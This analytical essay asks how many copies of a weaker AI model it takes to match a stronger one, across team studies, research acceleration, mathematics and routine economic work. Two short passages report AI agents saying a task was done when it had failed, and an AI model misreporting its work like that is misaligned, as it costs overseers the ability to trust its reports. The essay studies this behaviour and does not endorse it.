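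Four runs by DeepSeek's model solved fewer tasks than one run by Opus, so the substitution rate between them is above 4. On the hour-long security repairs of CWE-bench, two attempts by the same DeepSeek model roughly matched one by Opus. This is consistent with long chains favoring the stronger model, though the two benchmarks differ in more than length. DeepSeek's attempts on CWE-bench cost about a fiftieth as much as Opus's. If the price difference is similar on longer work, a rival could afford many more than four runs, provided it had tests as good as the hidden ones.

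The agents were poor at finding their own errors. Only 12% of failed steps came close to the time limit, and in 52% of failed steps the agent reported that it had finished and mentioned no problem. Across all models, 57% of the steps with such a report had failed. For Opus the figure was 26%, so its reports, like its code, were more reliable.

Agents that failed had often tested their work only against their own reading of the requirements, while agents that passed the same steps had more often used something independent, such as an official test suite or the original program. A country with weaker models could therefore gain a lot from collecting good tests for the work it cares about, and these tests would help its strongest model too.

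### Dividing one job among many copies

Instead of having each copy attempt the whole job, a country can divide the job among them. Amdahl's law, an old result from computer engineering, limits how much time this can save. If a share *f* of the work can run in parallel and the rest has to happen in order, *N* workers finish faster than one by a factor of

speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *N*)

Adding workers can at most double the speed if half of the work can be done in parallel, and can raise it at most 20-fold if 95% can.

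A faster model also speeds up the serial part of a job, which adding copies can't do. If 90% of a job can run in parallel, an unlimited number of slow copies finishes it ten times faster than one slow copy. Nine copies that work twice as fast finish it in the same time. This limit, known as Amdahl's law, matters when one job is urgent, but a country with thousands of separate jobs can give each copy its own job and lose nothing.

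In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested the law on teams of one to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each job consisted of 20 programming subtasks. In the most parallel version, 18 subtasks were independent. In a mixed version, 10 were independent, and in the most serial version, 16 depended on one another. The researchers assigned the subtasks in advance so that the agents didn't have to negotiate.

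For five agents, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to 3.6 on the most parallel version of the task, 1.7 on the mixed one and 1.2 on the most serial one. The teams' actual speedups followed the same order but were mostly below these limits. The typical speedup was about 2.2 on the most parallel version and practically zero on the most serial. Agents that chose their own subtasks also had to spend effort on coordination and sometimes interfered with each other's work.

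Putting several agents on the same question can improve the answer instead of the speed, but only if they contribute different evidence. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, estimate how many independent agents a team is worth. If *ρ* is the correlation between any two agents' answers, the effective size of a team of *N* is

*N*<sub>eff</sub> = *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

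With a correlation of 0.5, ten agents have an effective size of 1.8, and a million agents have an effective size of 2. The correlation may fall as the team grows. Bertalanič and Fortuna model this as *ρ* = *c* ÷ *N*<sup>*β*</sup>. If *β* is zero, the effective size can never exceed 1 ÷ *c*. If *β* is between zero and one, the effective size keeps growing, but more and more slowly. It grows in proportion to the team only if *β* is at least one.

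The researchers had up to 30 small models answer questions, read each other's answers and revise their own. Thirty debating agents were equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones on multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on mathematics problems. When the agents revised their mathematics answers without seeing anyone else's, the figure was about 6. But much of that variety came from different wrong answers, and the ceiling on the figure remained when the researchers measured only whether answers were right. Of the changes they tried, only mixing models from different developers raised the ceiling.

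Most of these models had 7 to 32 billion parameters. A low effective team size does little harm when the agents agree because they are right. The result applies to teams that settle on an answer among themselves. If an outside test can recognize a correct answer, only one copy needs to find it, even if all the others disagree.

More agents can also make a team worse. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested teams on long series of coding, research and database tasks. Larger teams didn't always do better, and a smaller team with a better system for remembering what had worked on earlier tasks could beat a larger one.

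### Two studies of teams at equal cost

Teams of agents often do well in experiments because they use more computation than the single agent they compete with. Two studies from the autumn of 2026 tried to remove this advantage and reached opposite results. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) found no benefit from a team. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of a small Qwen model could beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at the same cost.

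| | Dylan and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | One 7-billion-parameter model in every role | Qwen3.8-27B against GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Team | A planner, an executor and a critic | Ten equal agents with a shared forum |
| Tasks | 134 simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) and 80 shopping tasks (WebShop) | Eight engineering and research tasks, mostly with 12 hours per agent |
| Scoring | Result of a single attempt | Best result that a scorer had verified |
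| Meaning of equal cost | Same number of model calls while tuning the instructions | Same number of dollars |
| Result | No significant difference | Qwen teams ahead on four of eight tasks |

In the first study, the team completed 76.9% of the household tasks and the single agent 75.4%, a difference of two tasks that could easily be chance. The team also made 1.8 times as many model calls per task. On WebShop, which gives partial credit between 0 and 1, the team scored 0.185 and the single agent 0.245. The critic never changed the executor's decision. When the researchers gave the team two to three times as much computation for tuning, it only matched the single agent.

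In the second study, each agent had its own workspace and produced complete solutions, which it could usually submit to an automatic scorer as it worked. The tasks included writing faster code for AI chips, proving mathematical statements in a form that a computer can check, and locating a source of groundwater pollution. Agents in a team could post their results on a forum, and many used short labels such as "WIN" and "FAIL". Each team was scored on its best solution, and the researchers then kept the best result from several teams.

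The two studies tested different kinds of teamwork. The planner, executor and critic worked on one action at a time in a single attempt, and all three shared the same model's blind spots. Wang and colleagues' agents explored different solutions at once and told each other which ones the scorer had confirmed, and only the best solution counted. Teams with a manager that assigned the work did worse on all three tasks Wang and colleagues report, which agrees with the other study.

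Team size also matters. With 100 Qwen agents on each task, ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on 10 of 12 tasks. They also beat a single team of 100 by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where the researchers ran one. Agents in a team copy each other's best solution, which helps a small team but makes a large one settle on one solution too early.

Wang and colleagues explain the results with a simple statistical model. If scores follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the expected best of *N* attempts is roughly

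*μ* + *σ* × √(2 ln *N*)

The exact gain is 1.5 standard deviations for ten attempts and 2.5 for 100. Ten times as many attempts therefore add only about one standard deviation, while a higher mean counts in full. A small team raises the mean, and running several teams still gives some benefit from picking the best. GPT-5.6 Sol has a high mean but varies little, so extra runs add little to its score. (The bell curve fits some tasks badly, and the model predicted the wrong winner between teams and separate agents on three of the 12.)

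### What the Qwen result says about quantity

Wang and colleagues priced GPT-5.6 Sol at OpenAI's list prices, which were $4 per million input tokens, $0.40 for stored input and $20 for output. They ran Qwen on H200 chips at $4.54 per chip-hour. Four chips served 12 agents for 12 hours on most tasks, which comes to $18.16 per agent and about $182 per team. These are the three tasks for which they give full figures at the price of five Sol agents:

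| Task | Qwen agents | Qwen score | Score of five Sol agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping underground density from gravity data | 40 | 29.0 | 19.7 |
| Classifying the nodes of a network | 30 | 86.9 | 84.6 |
| Formal mathematical proofs | 80 | 52.0 | 47.9 |

On these tasks, 6 to 16 copies of Qwen were enough to replace one copy of Sol. The fourth win was in active learning, where a program chooses which data people should label. When priced by the token instead of by chip time, Qwen matched or beat Sol on six of the eight tasks.

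This is evidence for quantity, since a small open-weight Chinese model beat an expensive American one on difficult work. But it doesn't settle the comparison between countries, because profit probably makes up a larger share of OpenAI's list price than of the chip rental price. For a country that is short of chips but not money, Sol may therefore be a better choice than it looks from price alone.

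Agents also need chips to check their work. On the tasks that involved writing code for AI chips, each agent needed its own H100 to measure how fast its programs ran. A team of 100 agents would use 40 H200s to run the model and 100 H100s to test the agents' code, and the price per agent covers only the H200s. Sol won the one task of this kind in the eight-task comparison.

The Sol agents also worked alone. OpenAI could have put them in teams, but it isn't clear how much that would have helped. When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a stronger model than Qwen3.8-27B, teams clearly beat separate agents on only two or three of eight tasks. On several of the others, a single DeepSeek agent did so well that a team had little room to improve.

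A better model can still make a large difference when agents are organized the same way. In one task, agents attacked a web browser and were scored from 0 to 16 on how far they got through a series of milestones. The best result from 100 Qwen agents in ten teams was 7. Agents using DeepSeek's model reached 16, whether they worked in teams or alone.

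## Research: how many extra researchers a smarter one is worth

Extra copies of a model tend to add less in research than in work made up of many separate jobs, because researchers can duplicate each other's discoveries. A company with a million invoices has to process every one, but a laboratory has to discover a new training method only once, and a second researcher who finds the same method adds nothing.

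Suppose a field has 50 promising ideas and each researcher tests one at random. Fifty researchers would test about 32 different ideas and 100 researchers about 43, so doubling the number of researchers increases the number of ideas tested by only 36%. A manager could avoid the overlap by assigning the ideas, but someone has to think of them first. Copies of the same model probably overlap more than people do, since they tend to think of the same ideas.

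Much research also has to happen in order, because researchers need the result of one experiment to design the next. In AI research, both people and models need chips to run experiments, so if a laboratory adds researchers but no chips, each researcher can run fewer experiments. The case for a stronger model therefore looks best in AI research.

### Converting ability into numbers

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a simple formula for the pace of progress in AI software. Leaving out the tendency of ideas to get harder to find, the pace is proportional to

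(*N*<sup>*λ*</sup> × *v*)<sup>*α*</sup> × *C*<sup>1 − *α*</sup>

where *N* is the number of researchers working in parallel, *v* is how fast each one thinks, and *C* is the computing power available for experiments. The exponent *λ* would be 1 if researchers never got in each other's way, and *α* is the share of progress that comes from thinking and not from experiments. Davidson and Houlden's middle estimates are 0.6 for *λ* and 0.5 for *α*, which makes the pace proportional to *N*<sup>0.3</sup> × *v*<sup>0.5</sup> × *C*<sup>0.5</sup>.

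Having 30 times as many researchers then speeds up progress 2.8-fold, while having researchers who think 30 times as fast speeds it up 5.5-fold. A laboratory would need about 290 times as many researchers at the old speed to get the same 5.5-fold speedup.

The formula has no term for ability, so Tom Davidson converts ability into an equivalent number of researchers. In his illustration, one standard deviation of ability is worth as much as three times as many researchers, and either one speeds up progress 1.5-fold. If the pace grows as *N*<sup>*x*</sup>, then 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 1.5, and

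*x* = ln(1.5) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 0.37

Davidson then assumes that each further standard deviation makes progress another 1.5 times faster, which is equivalent to tripling the number of researchers working in parallel. A researcher who speeds up progress tenfold would then be about 5.7 standard deviations above the average, and worth 3<sup>5.7</sup>, or roughly 500, average researchers.

The answer is very sensitive to the exponent. Davidson and Houlden's own range for it, after allowing for limited chips, is 0.15 to 0.6, and they know of no good evidence on how much parallel researchers get in each other's way. These are the numbers of parallel researchers that would match a given speed-up:

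| Speed-up from greater ability | Exponent 0.6 | Exponent 0.37 | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3 | 7 | 10 | 100 |
| 4-fold | 10 | 43 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 10-fold | 46 | 500 | 2,200 | 4.6 million |

Davidson accepts that perhaps no number of average researchers could replace the brilliant one, and he calls it extremely unrealistic to assume that literal copies would keep adding value at the same rate. He assumes it anyway because most of the "copies" in his model stand for greater ability, which he expects to keep adding value. He hopes the two unrealistic steps roughly cancel out. They don't cancel for a country that plans to run more copies of a weaker model, because its copies are literal. In that case, the figure of 500 average researchers is better read as a minimum.

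Another argument is that extra ability helps more above the human range than within it, because the first researcher at a new level of ability can easily find ideas that nobody before it could have found. Davidson finds this interesting and suggests testing whether the benefit of extra ability rises as people get closer to the very best in their field.

### What a lag of six to eight months is worth

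Davidson gives two estimates of how much research speeds up when a laboratory trains its model with ten times more effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods). His own middle assumptions imply a 4-fold speedup. His other estimate is 2.2-fold. It combines AI 2027's survey of what a laboratory staffed entirely by top researchers could achieve with AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of how much compute separates a better expert from a worse one.

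With the exponent of 0.37, ten times the training compute is worth about 43 times as many copies under the higher estimate and about 8.5 times as many under the lower one. The lower estimate implies that a laboratory would do better to run ten times as many copies of its old model than to train a new one with ten times the compute. Davidson noticed this implication and thought it seemed wrong, which is a reason to favor the higher estimate.

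Effective training compute has recently grown about tenfold per year, according to Davidson and Houlden. At that rate, a lag of six to eight months means a 3.2- to 4.6-fold difference in effective compute. By the two estimates, that difference would speed up research 1.5- to 2.5-fold, and a rival would need about 3 to 12 copies of its model to match one copy of the leader's. With an exponent of 0.3, it would need about 4 to 22 copies.

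That is a smaller advantage than the case for quality might suggest, but it assumes that both sides have the same number of chips for experiments. If China had one-sixth as many and everything else were equal, its pace under the formula would be 41% of the American one. To make up the difference, it would need 20 times as many AI researchers, which would also need chips.

The AI Futures Project also expects chips to limit how much extra researchers can add. In its model, when a laboratory's talent pool grows 1,000-fold, with every AI researcher as productive as the best human researchers, progress speeds up only 25-fold.

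### Choosing better experiments

A laboratory that can't get more chips can still make better use of the ones it has. *TastyBench* describes research taste, the ability to pick the right experiment and interpret its result, as a multiplier on computing power.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of this ability on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The model under test designed the experiments and drew conclusions from them. A separate agent, the same in every run, wrote the code and ran the experiments on a single H100 chip for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

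A model's compute multiplier is the amount of chip time the best human attempt needed to reach a given score, divided by the amount the model needed. The final score ignores how quickly the model got there:

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Final score relative to best human attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 |
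| Best human attempts | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

Claude Opus 5.5 used chip time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and 3.9 times as efficiently as GLM 5.3, the better of the two Chinese models tested. Frontier models' efficiency relative to the best human attempts has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so a 3.9-fold gap corresponds to about six months of progress. That is close to Epoch's estimate that GLM 5.3 is six to seven months behind Opus 5.5. The estimates for individual models are uncertain, and Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any one of them.

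Good taste in choosing experiments matters most to the side with fewer chips, because that side can't make up for a bad choice by running several more experiments. To cancel a six-fold disadvantage in chips, China would need a model that chooses experiments six times as efficiently as the American one. Its best model in this test is only about a quarter as efficient, so the two disadvantages multiply.

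Extra chips may not fully make up for poor taste either. Each TasteVal run used one chip and ran one experiment at a time, so GLM 5.3's lower multiplier means it needs 3.9 times as long on the same chip. With four chips it could run four experiments at once, but it wouldn't get four times as many chances to learn from one result before designing the next.

The weaker models compare better on final scores. GLM 5.3 reached 78% of Opus 5.5's score after the full 40 hours, so a country that isn't in a hurry could get most of the result from the weaker model.

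More thinking can also make up for some lack of ability. Jaffe and Sherburn did not let the older Claude Opus 5.0 idle until it had written 200,000 tokens or its current experiment had finished. It then predicted results, set criteria for stopping an experiment, and searched the literature more widely. Its efficiency rose about 1.4-fold, although the difference could be due to chance. It was no longer clearly worse than Opus 5.5, but it cost 42% more to run.

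TasteVal probably overstates how good AI models are at real research. Every task has a quick and reliable score, and when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell by about half. They also found no new methods among 540 model submissions, only existing ones that the models had tuned, combined or modified. The human submissions contained no new methods either. So the test can't show what a model with original ideas would be worth.

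It also leaves out the choice of problem. In a separate Anthropic test, models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the test's answers 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model it tested, reached 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### What large numbers of agents added in mathematics

Several of the best-known mathematical results of 2026 came from strong models running in large numbers:

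| Result | Type of work | Agents | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler equations | New proof | Nearly 100 | About 50 hours |
| Navier–Stokes equations | New proof | About 10,000 | 88 hours |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Computer-checked version of a human proof | Dozens | 11 days |
| Classification of finite simple groups | Computer-checked version of a human proof | Dozens | 24 days |

The last two each rewrote a proof that mathematicians already had in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. This work is easy to split among many agents. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem required 29,500 intermediate theorems. DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, describes how its Prove2Me platform arranged the statements in one shared tree so that many agents could work in parallel. Anthropic reports that the agents wrote about six billion tokens.

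According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, a mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same job took the result as evidence of what formalization (rewriting proofs for a computer) can now do. He said the result reveals nothing about mathematics.

The classification of finite simple groups, a catalog of the basic building blocks of symmetry, has a human proof of about 15,000 pages. Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version in October. The startup's software translates a problem into Lean and then develops a proof (Axios, *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*, 2026). The classification needs less advanced machinery than Fermat's Last Theorem, so much of the difficulty is the length of the proof, which more copies of an AI can help with.

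The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how an internal model proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI told some groups of agents to prove that a flow always stays smooth and others to prove the opposite. It encouraged them to try different approaches, then collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them on.

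Having many agents helped here because nobody knew which answer was right or which approach would work. But it is hard to say how much it helped, because during the run OpenAI also gave the agents its new solution to the related Euler problem, moved agents over from other problems, and switched to a version of the model with more training. OpenAI didn't report a run with fewer agents for comparison.

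The Euler problem suggests that the model mattered a lot. It had also been a major open problem, but the same internal model solved it with about a hundredth as many agents. OpenAI acknowledges that two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had already solved another version of it. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method for Navier–Stokes, which OpenAI denies. Scientific American reports that the methods were similar. If OpenAI did work independently, the two teams duplicated each other's work.

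The Navier–Stokes run wasn't especially large for a national chip supply. Its agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, which OpenAI could produce in ten minutes, based on Epoch's 2025 estimate of its capacity. A stronger model takes more chip time per token, so the run used a larger share of capacity than this comparison suggests. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). A large Chinese company could afford that, so a shortage of copies probably doesn't explain why no Chinese company solved the problem first.

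No weaker model running at a larger scale seems to have made a comparable discovery. This is only weak evidence that many weaker agents can't make one, because nobody appears to have run a million agents of a weaker model on the same problem. In the nearest case, Wang and colleagues' teams of Qwen agents beat GPT-5.6 Sol at formal proofs, but those problems were much smaller.

After OpenAI's internal model found the Navier–Stokes proof, a weaker model, GPT-6 Astra, translated it into Lean in 17 hours. A country could likewise save its strongest model for finding ideas and use many copies of a cheaper one to check them.

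### Does a lead in research grow?

AI research is unusual because it produces models that can do more AI research. A country whose models are better at this research improves them faster, which makes them better researchers still, so a small lead could grow into a large one.

Davidson and Houlden estimate how strong this feedback would be once AI can do all the research. If a company replaced each human researcher with 30 equally able AI researchers who think 30 times as fast, they expect its software progress would speed up about 8-fold at first, with a range of 2- to 32-fold.

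Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on how many times software improves twofold when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if this number is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Davidson and Houlden's middle estimate is 1.2, at which each twofold improvement takes only about 3% less time than the one before. At the top of their range, 3.6, it takes 14% less time, and at the bottom, 0.4, it takes 37% more. The middle estimate therefore gives a large initial jump followed by slow acceleration, but they aren't sure progress would accelerate at all.

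Even a lead that stays the same in months would become more valuable if software progress sped up. If it were eight times as fast, a rival six months behind would be missing four years of software progress at today's pace. Davidson and Houlden attribute about half of recent AI progress to software and the rest to computing power, so this would be like being about two years behind today.

The effect is still modest. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. It also asked researchers how much of their team's computing power, and separately how much of its staff, they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of computing power and 40% of staff. In Davidson and Houlden's formula, losing that much computing power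 is equivalent to losing a speed-up of about 20%, and losing that many staff is equivalent to losing one of about 17%. The two results are surprisingly close, though a survey and a rough formula can't give a precise estimate.

NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that TasteVal is part of the reason Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, now thinks AI that fully improves itself is more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028.

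The main objection is that discoveries spread to competitors. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, several competitors built their own within months, some with several times less training compute. Just knowing that something is possible helps. OpenAI began its own Navier–Stokes effort after hearing a rumor that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems.

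Imitation can keep a rival close, but Epoch AI doubts it can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. The leaders can copy their rivals too, especially if those rivals publish their models. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, so they still need to do research despite copying. Epoch thinks distillation helps more, but probably narrows the gap only several-fold.

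Chinese models are about as far behind now as they were from 2023 to 2025, which fits China keeping pace through imitation better than it fits a growing US lead. But AI did little of the research for most of that time, so this is weak evidence about a period in which AI does most of it.

An imitator also needs time to use what it copies. Epoch allows three months for a new training run, even if the rival understands a new method on the day the leader's model comes out. If software progress were eight times as fast and training runs took as long as they do now, those three months would set the rival back by two years of software progress at today's pace.

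## Routine economic work

A better idea nearly always helps in research, but in much ordinary work, more intelligence eventually stops improving the result. For example, if a system already routes a phone call to the right department, a more intelligent one cannot route it better.

In routine economic work, a result is worth a fixed amount if it meets the required standard and nothing if it doesn't. If both countries' models meet the standard, one copy of the weaker model can do the same job as one copy of the stronger model, so the substitution rate is 1. The amount of work done then depends on the cost per task and the number of copies. If only the stronger model meets the standard, the weaker one is useless except on tasks where repeated attempts sometimes succeed.

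Routing calls, checking parts for scratches with a camera and translating product listings are plausible examples of routine work. How good a model must be depends on the job as well as the activity. A model that translates product listings well enough may not be good enough for contracts, where one wrong word can be expensive.

American companies already choose models to suit the task. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic recommends its small Haiku 5.5 model for the simplest high-volume work, such as classifying, routing and extracting information. It recommends Opus 5.5 for most other tasks, even though Fable 5.2 is stronger. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues argue that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. They built their benchmark around fields where they expect better models to matter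 most, such as chip design and cybersecurity, and left out government and real estate.

Few models do even simple work perfectly, so a price comparison should also count the cost of mistakes. Global Times (2026) reports that an AI agent helps route requests to a public service hotline in Liaoning province with more than 90% accuracy, which means up to one request in ten may be misrouted. Suppose a request takes 1,000 tokens to read. Reading it costs 0.8 cents with Fable 5.2, at $8 per million input tokens, and 0.01 cents with Meta's Muse Ember, which costs $0.10 per million according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. If each misrouted request wastes 50 cents of staff time, Fable 5.2 is worth its price only if it prevents at least 1.6 more mistakes per 100 requests. It might therefore be worthwhile for a hotline with a 10% error rate, but not for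 one with a 1% error rate, even if it made no mistakes.

Simple threshold work also needs few chips. Routing a billion requests a day at 1,000 tokens each would take about 1 trillion tokens, or 0.2% of China's reported daily token use in June. The limit on this kind of work is how many organizations adopt AI.

### Why average scores hide the threshold

Suppose one model scores 70 out of 100 on every task, and another scores 100 on half the tasks and 20 on the rest. The first has the higher average, 70 against 60. But an employer who accepts only work that scores at least 90 can use the second model for half the tasks and the first for none.

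The software company Zapier tests AI models on business workflows that involve several applications. A model passes only if every part of the final result is correct. The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scores 53.9%, and Fable 5.2 scores 51.4%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

Failures are also hard to spot. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* cites an analysis in which earlier models reported the task as done in 72% to 91% of their failures, depending on the model. An employer who has to check every result saves less by using a cheap model.

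### Targets and measured use

China's government is promoting adoption through AI Plus, a program that aims to bring AI into every industry. The outline of the Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for the program's full implementation. People's Daily Online's *Thousand-fold surge in two years* (2026) lists two of the government's targets for 2027: three to five general-purpose models in deep use in manufacturing, and 1,000 advanced industrial agents. According to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), Beijing's goal for 2030 is a $100 billion AI industry that creates more than $1 trillion of additional value in other industries. The state's support for companies includes subsidized computing power.

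There is less evidence of actual use. The China Internet Network Information Center reported in 2026 that more than 30% of China's larger manufacturing firms use AI for tasks such as design, quality inspection and equipment maintenance. It also counted more than 700 million users of generative AI, about half the population. Both figures measure how widely people and firms use AI, but not how much they use it. A factory with one AI inspection camera may count the same as one that has reorganized production around AI.

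OpenRouter measures usage directly. In the week to April 4, 2026, Chinese models took the top six places and processed 12.27 trillion tokens. That is about 2 trillion a day, compared with 22 trillion for OpenAI's API. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare models and prices, so it probably overstates the Chinese share of the wider market.

Token shares also exaggerate the importance of cheap models. If customers spend half their money on a model that costs $1 per million tokens and half on one that costs $10, the cheap model accounts for 91% of the tokens.

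In a summer test before the launch of Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash model, developers used it to process more than 23 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in less than a week, about 20% of the platform's traffic. Zhipu said that Chinese-made chips served all of the requests, Huxiu reports. This suggests that China can do a lot of simple AI work without American chips, though use during a trial doesn't prove lasting demand.

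### What buyers pay

Cheap models look much less successful when measured by revenue. These are annualized figures, which estimate a year's revenue from a recent, shorter period:

| Company | Annualized revenue | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about $65 billion | July |
| OpenAI | more than $40 billion | July |
| ByteDance (AI models only) | about $4 billion | July |
| Zhipu | about $1 billion | July |
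| MiniMax | more than $0.8 billion | August |

All of the figures come from Huxiu, which credits the ByteDance estimate to the Chinese magazine Caixin. Anthropic's figure can be checked against its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its planned public share offering. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) reports from the filing that the company took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of the year, including about $17 billion in the third quarter. That quarter's revenue works out to $68 billion a year, so the figure in the table is about right.

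ByteDance reports far more tokens than OpenAI and Google together disclose for their APIs. Its model revenue is about 6 cents per million tokens. Dividing OpenAI's revenue by its API tokens gives about $5 per million, roughly 80 times as much. But OpenAI's revenue includes ChatGPT subscriptions, while its API count excludes ChatGPT's tokens. If a count that included its own products were four times its API count, as Google's nearly is, OpenAI's revenue would be about $1.25 per million tokens, or 20 times ByteDance's. The counting method could therefore explain a factor of four in the gap, and perhaps more, because OpenAI's token figure dates from April and its traffic has probably grown since.

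Purchasing power could explain much of the rest. Output per person is roughly six times as high in the United States as in China at market exchange rates, and saving an hour of work is worth more where wages are higher. Thorbecke points out in *Why China can’t quit ‘open’ AI* that China's technology culture is also known for refusing to pay for software.

American customers, however, can buy Chinese models at Chinese prices, and many still pay Anthropic several times as much. Local incomes can't explain that choice. Quality is probably a large part of the reason, though some of these customers may distrust Chinese suppliers or want faster answers. Anthropic charges twice the normal price to run Fable 5.2 at 2.5 times the speed, so it evidently expects some customers to pay for speed alone.

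Competition also holds down Chinese prices. Anyone with chips can sell access to an open-weight model, which pushes the price toward the cost of running it. Thorbecke notes that giving models away doesn't pay for training them. At MiniMax, token use grew 20-fold from January to July, while annualized revenue grew only about fivefold from February to August, so the company seems to have earned much less per token. Wu (2026), in *Are the US' AI models better than China's?*, sees this as a strategy in which cheap models for mass adoption reduce the profit margins of premium AI.

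Anthropic's margins still looked healthy in the spring. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) reports that the company made its first operating profit in the second quarter. Its quarterly revenue rose by $6.9 billion that quarter but by only $5.2 billion in the next, which could be an early sign that demand for its products is nearing saturation.

### Small differences in quality, large differences in revenue

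In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen explained why slightly better performers can earn much more than their rivals. Several mediocre concerts don't replace one excellent concert for listeners, and a popular singer can reach a much larger audience with little extra effort, especially through recordings.

In Rosen's model, using a service costs the buyer something besides its price, such as the time it takes to attend a concert. If *z* is the quality of the service, *v* the value of one unit of quality and *s* this extra cost, the price a seller can charge is

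*p* = *v* × *z* − *s*

Suppose a company spends $9 of staff time on instructing an AI agent and checking its work, whichever model it uses. It will then pay at most $1 for a weaker model whose work is worth $10, and at most $2 for a stronger model whose work is worth $11. A 10% difference in quality doubles the most it will pay. If the stronger model also attracts twice as many customers at those prices, its developer earns four times as much.

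AI only partly fits the economic model. A developer trains an AI system once for all its customers, much as a singer records a song once, but every answer the system generates takes up time on chips. If the leading company runs out of computing capacity, some of its customers have to use the second-best system.

The model also stops working when a task only requires meeting a threshold and both AI models meet it. The stronger AI's output is then worth no more than the weaker one's, and competition drives the price toward cost. The $100 billion that customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic is therefore mostly evidence about work that isn't yet routine. An economy could do a lot of routine work with AI while generating little revenue for AI companies.

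### Who gains from cheap tokens

ByteDance's low revenue is weak evidence that China benefits little from AI, because low prices leave more of the gain with customers. Suppose AI saves a customer $100 on a task and the AI company spends $2 on computing, for a total gain of $98. If the AI company charges $80, it keeps $78 and the customer gains $20. If it charges $3, it keeps $1 and the customer gains $97. As long as both are in the same country, that country gains $98 either way.

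The price matters more when the customer is abroad, because the AI company's country then gains $78 at the high price and only $1 at the low one. Cheap exports of Chinese models therefore give most of the economic benefit to foreign users, including American ones. Thorbecke cites one investor's estimate that, among companies that use open-source AI and pitch to the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, about 80% use Chinese models. JPMorganChase expects China to gain in other ways, through geopolitical leverage and influence over technical standards.

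High revenue is also a flawed measure. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). These customers added about $2 billion to Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year. They probably include other AI companies that distill Claude, which helps those companies catch up with Anthropic.

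Token counts can make cheap AI look more useful than it is, because people use a nearly free service even for things they hardly value. An industry analyst told Global Times that making a short drama can take far more tokens than drafting an article. The extra tokens don't make the drama more valuable. Productivity would be a better measure, but JPMorganChase found in May that the gains needed to justify US investment in AI hadn't yet appeared in the economy as a whole.

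### How much work is routine yet?

Epoch AI tested whether models could take over its staff's work. In the first full round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had about as much context as a new employee, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt without human help (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

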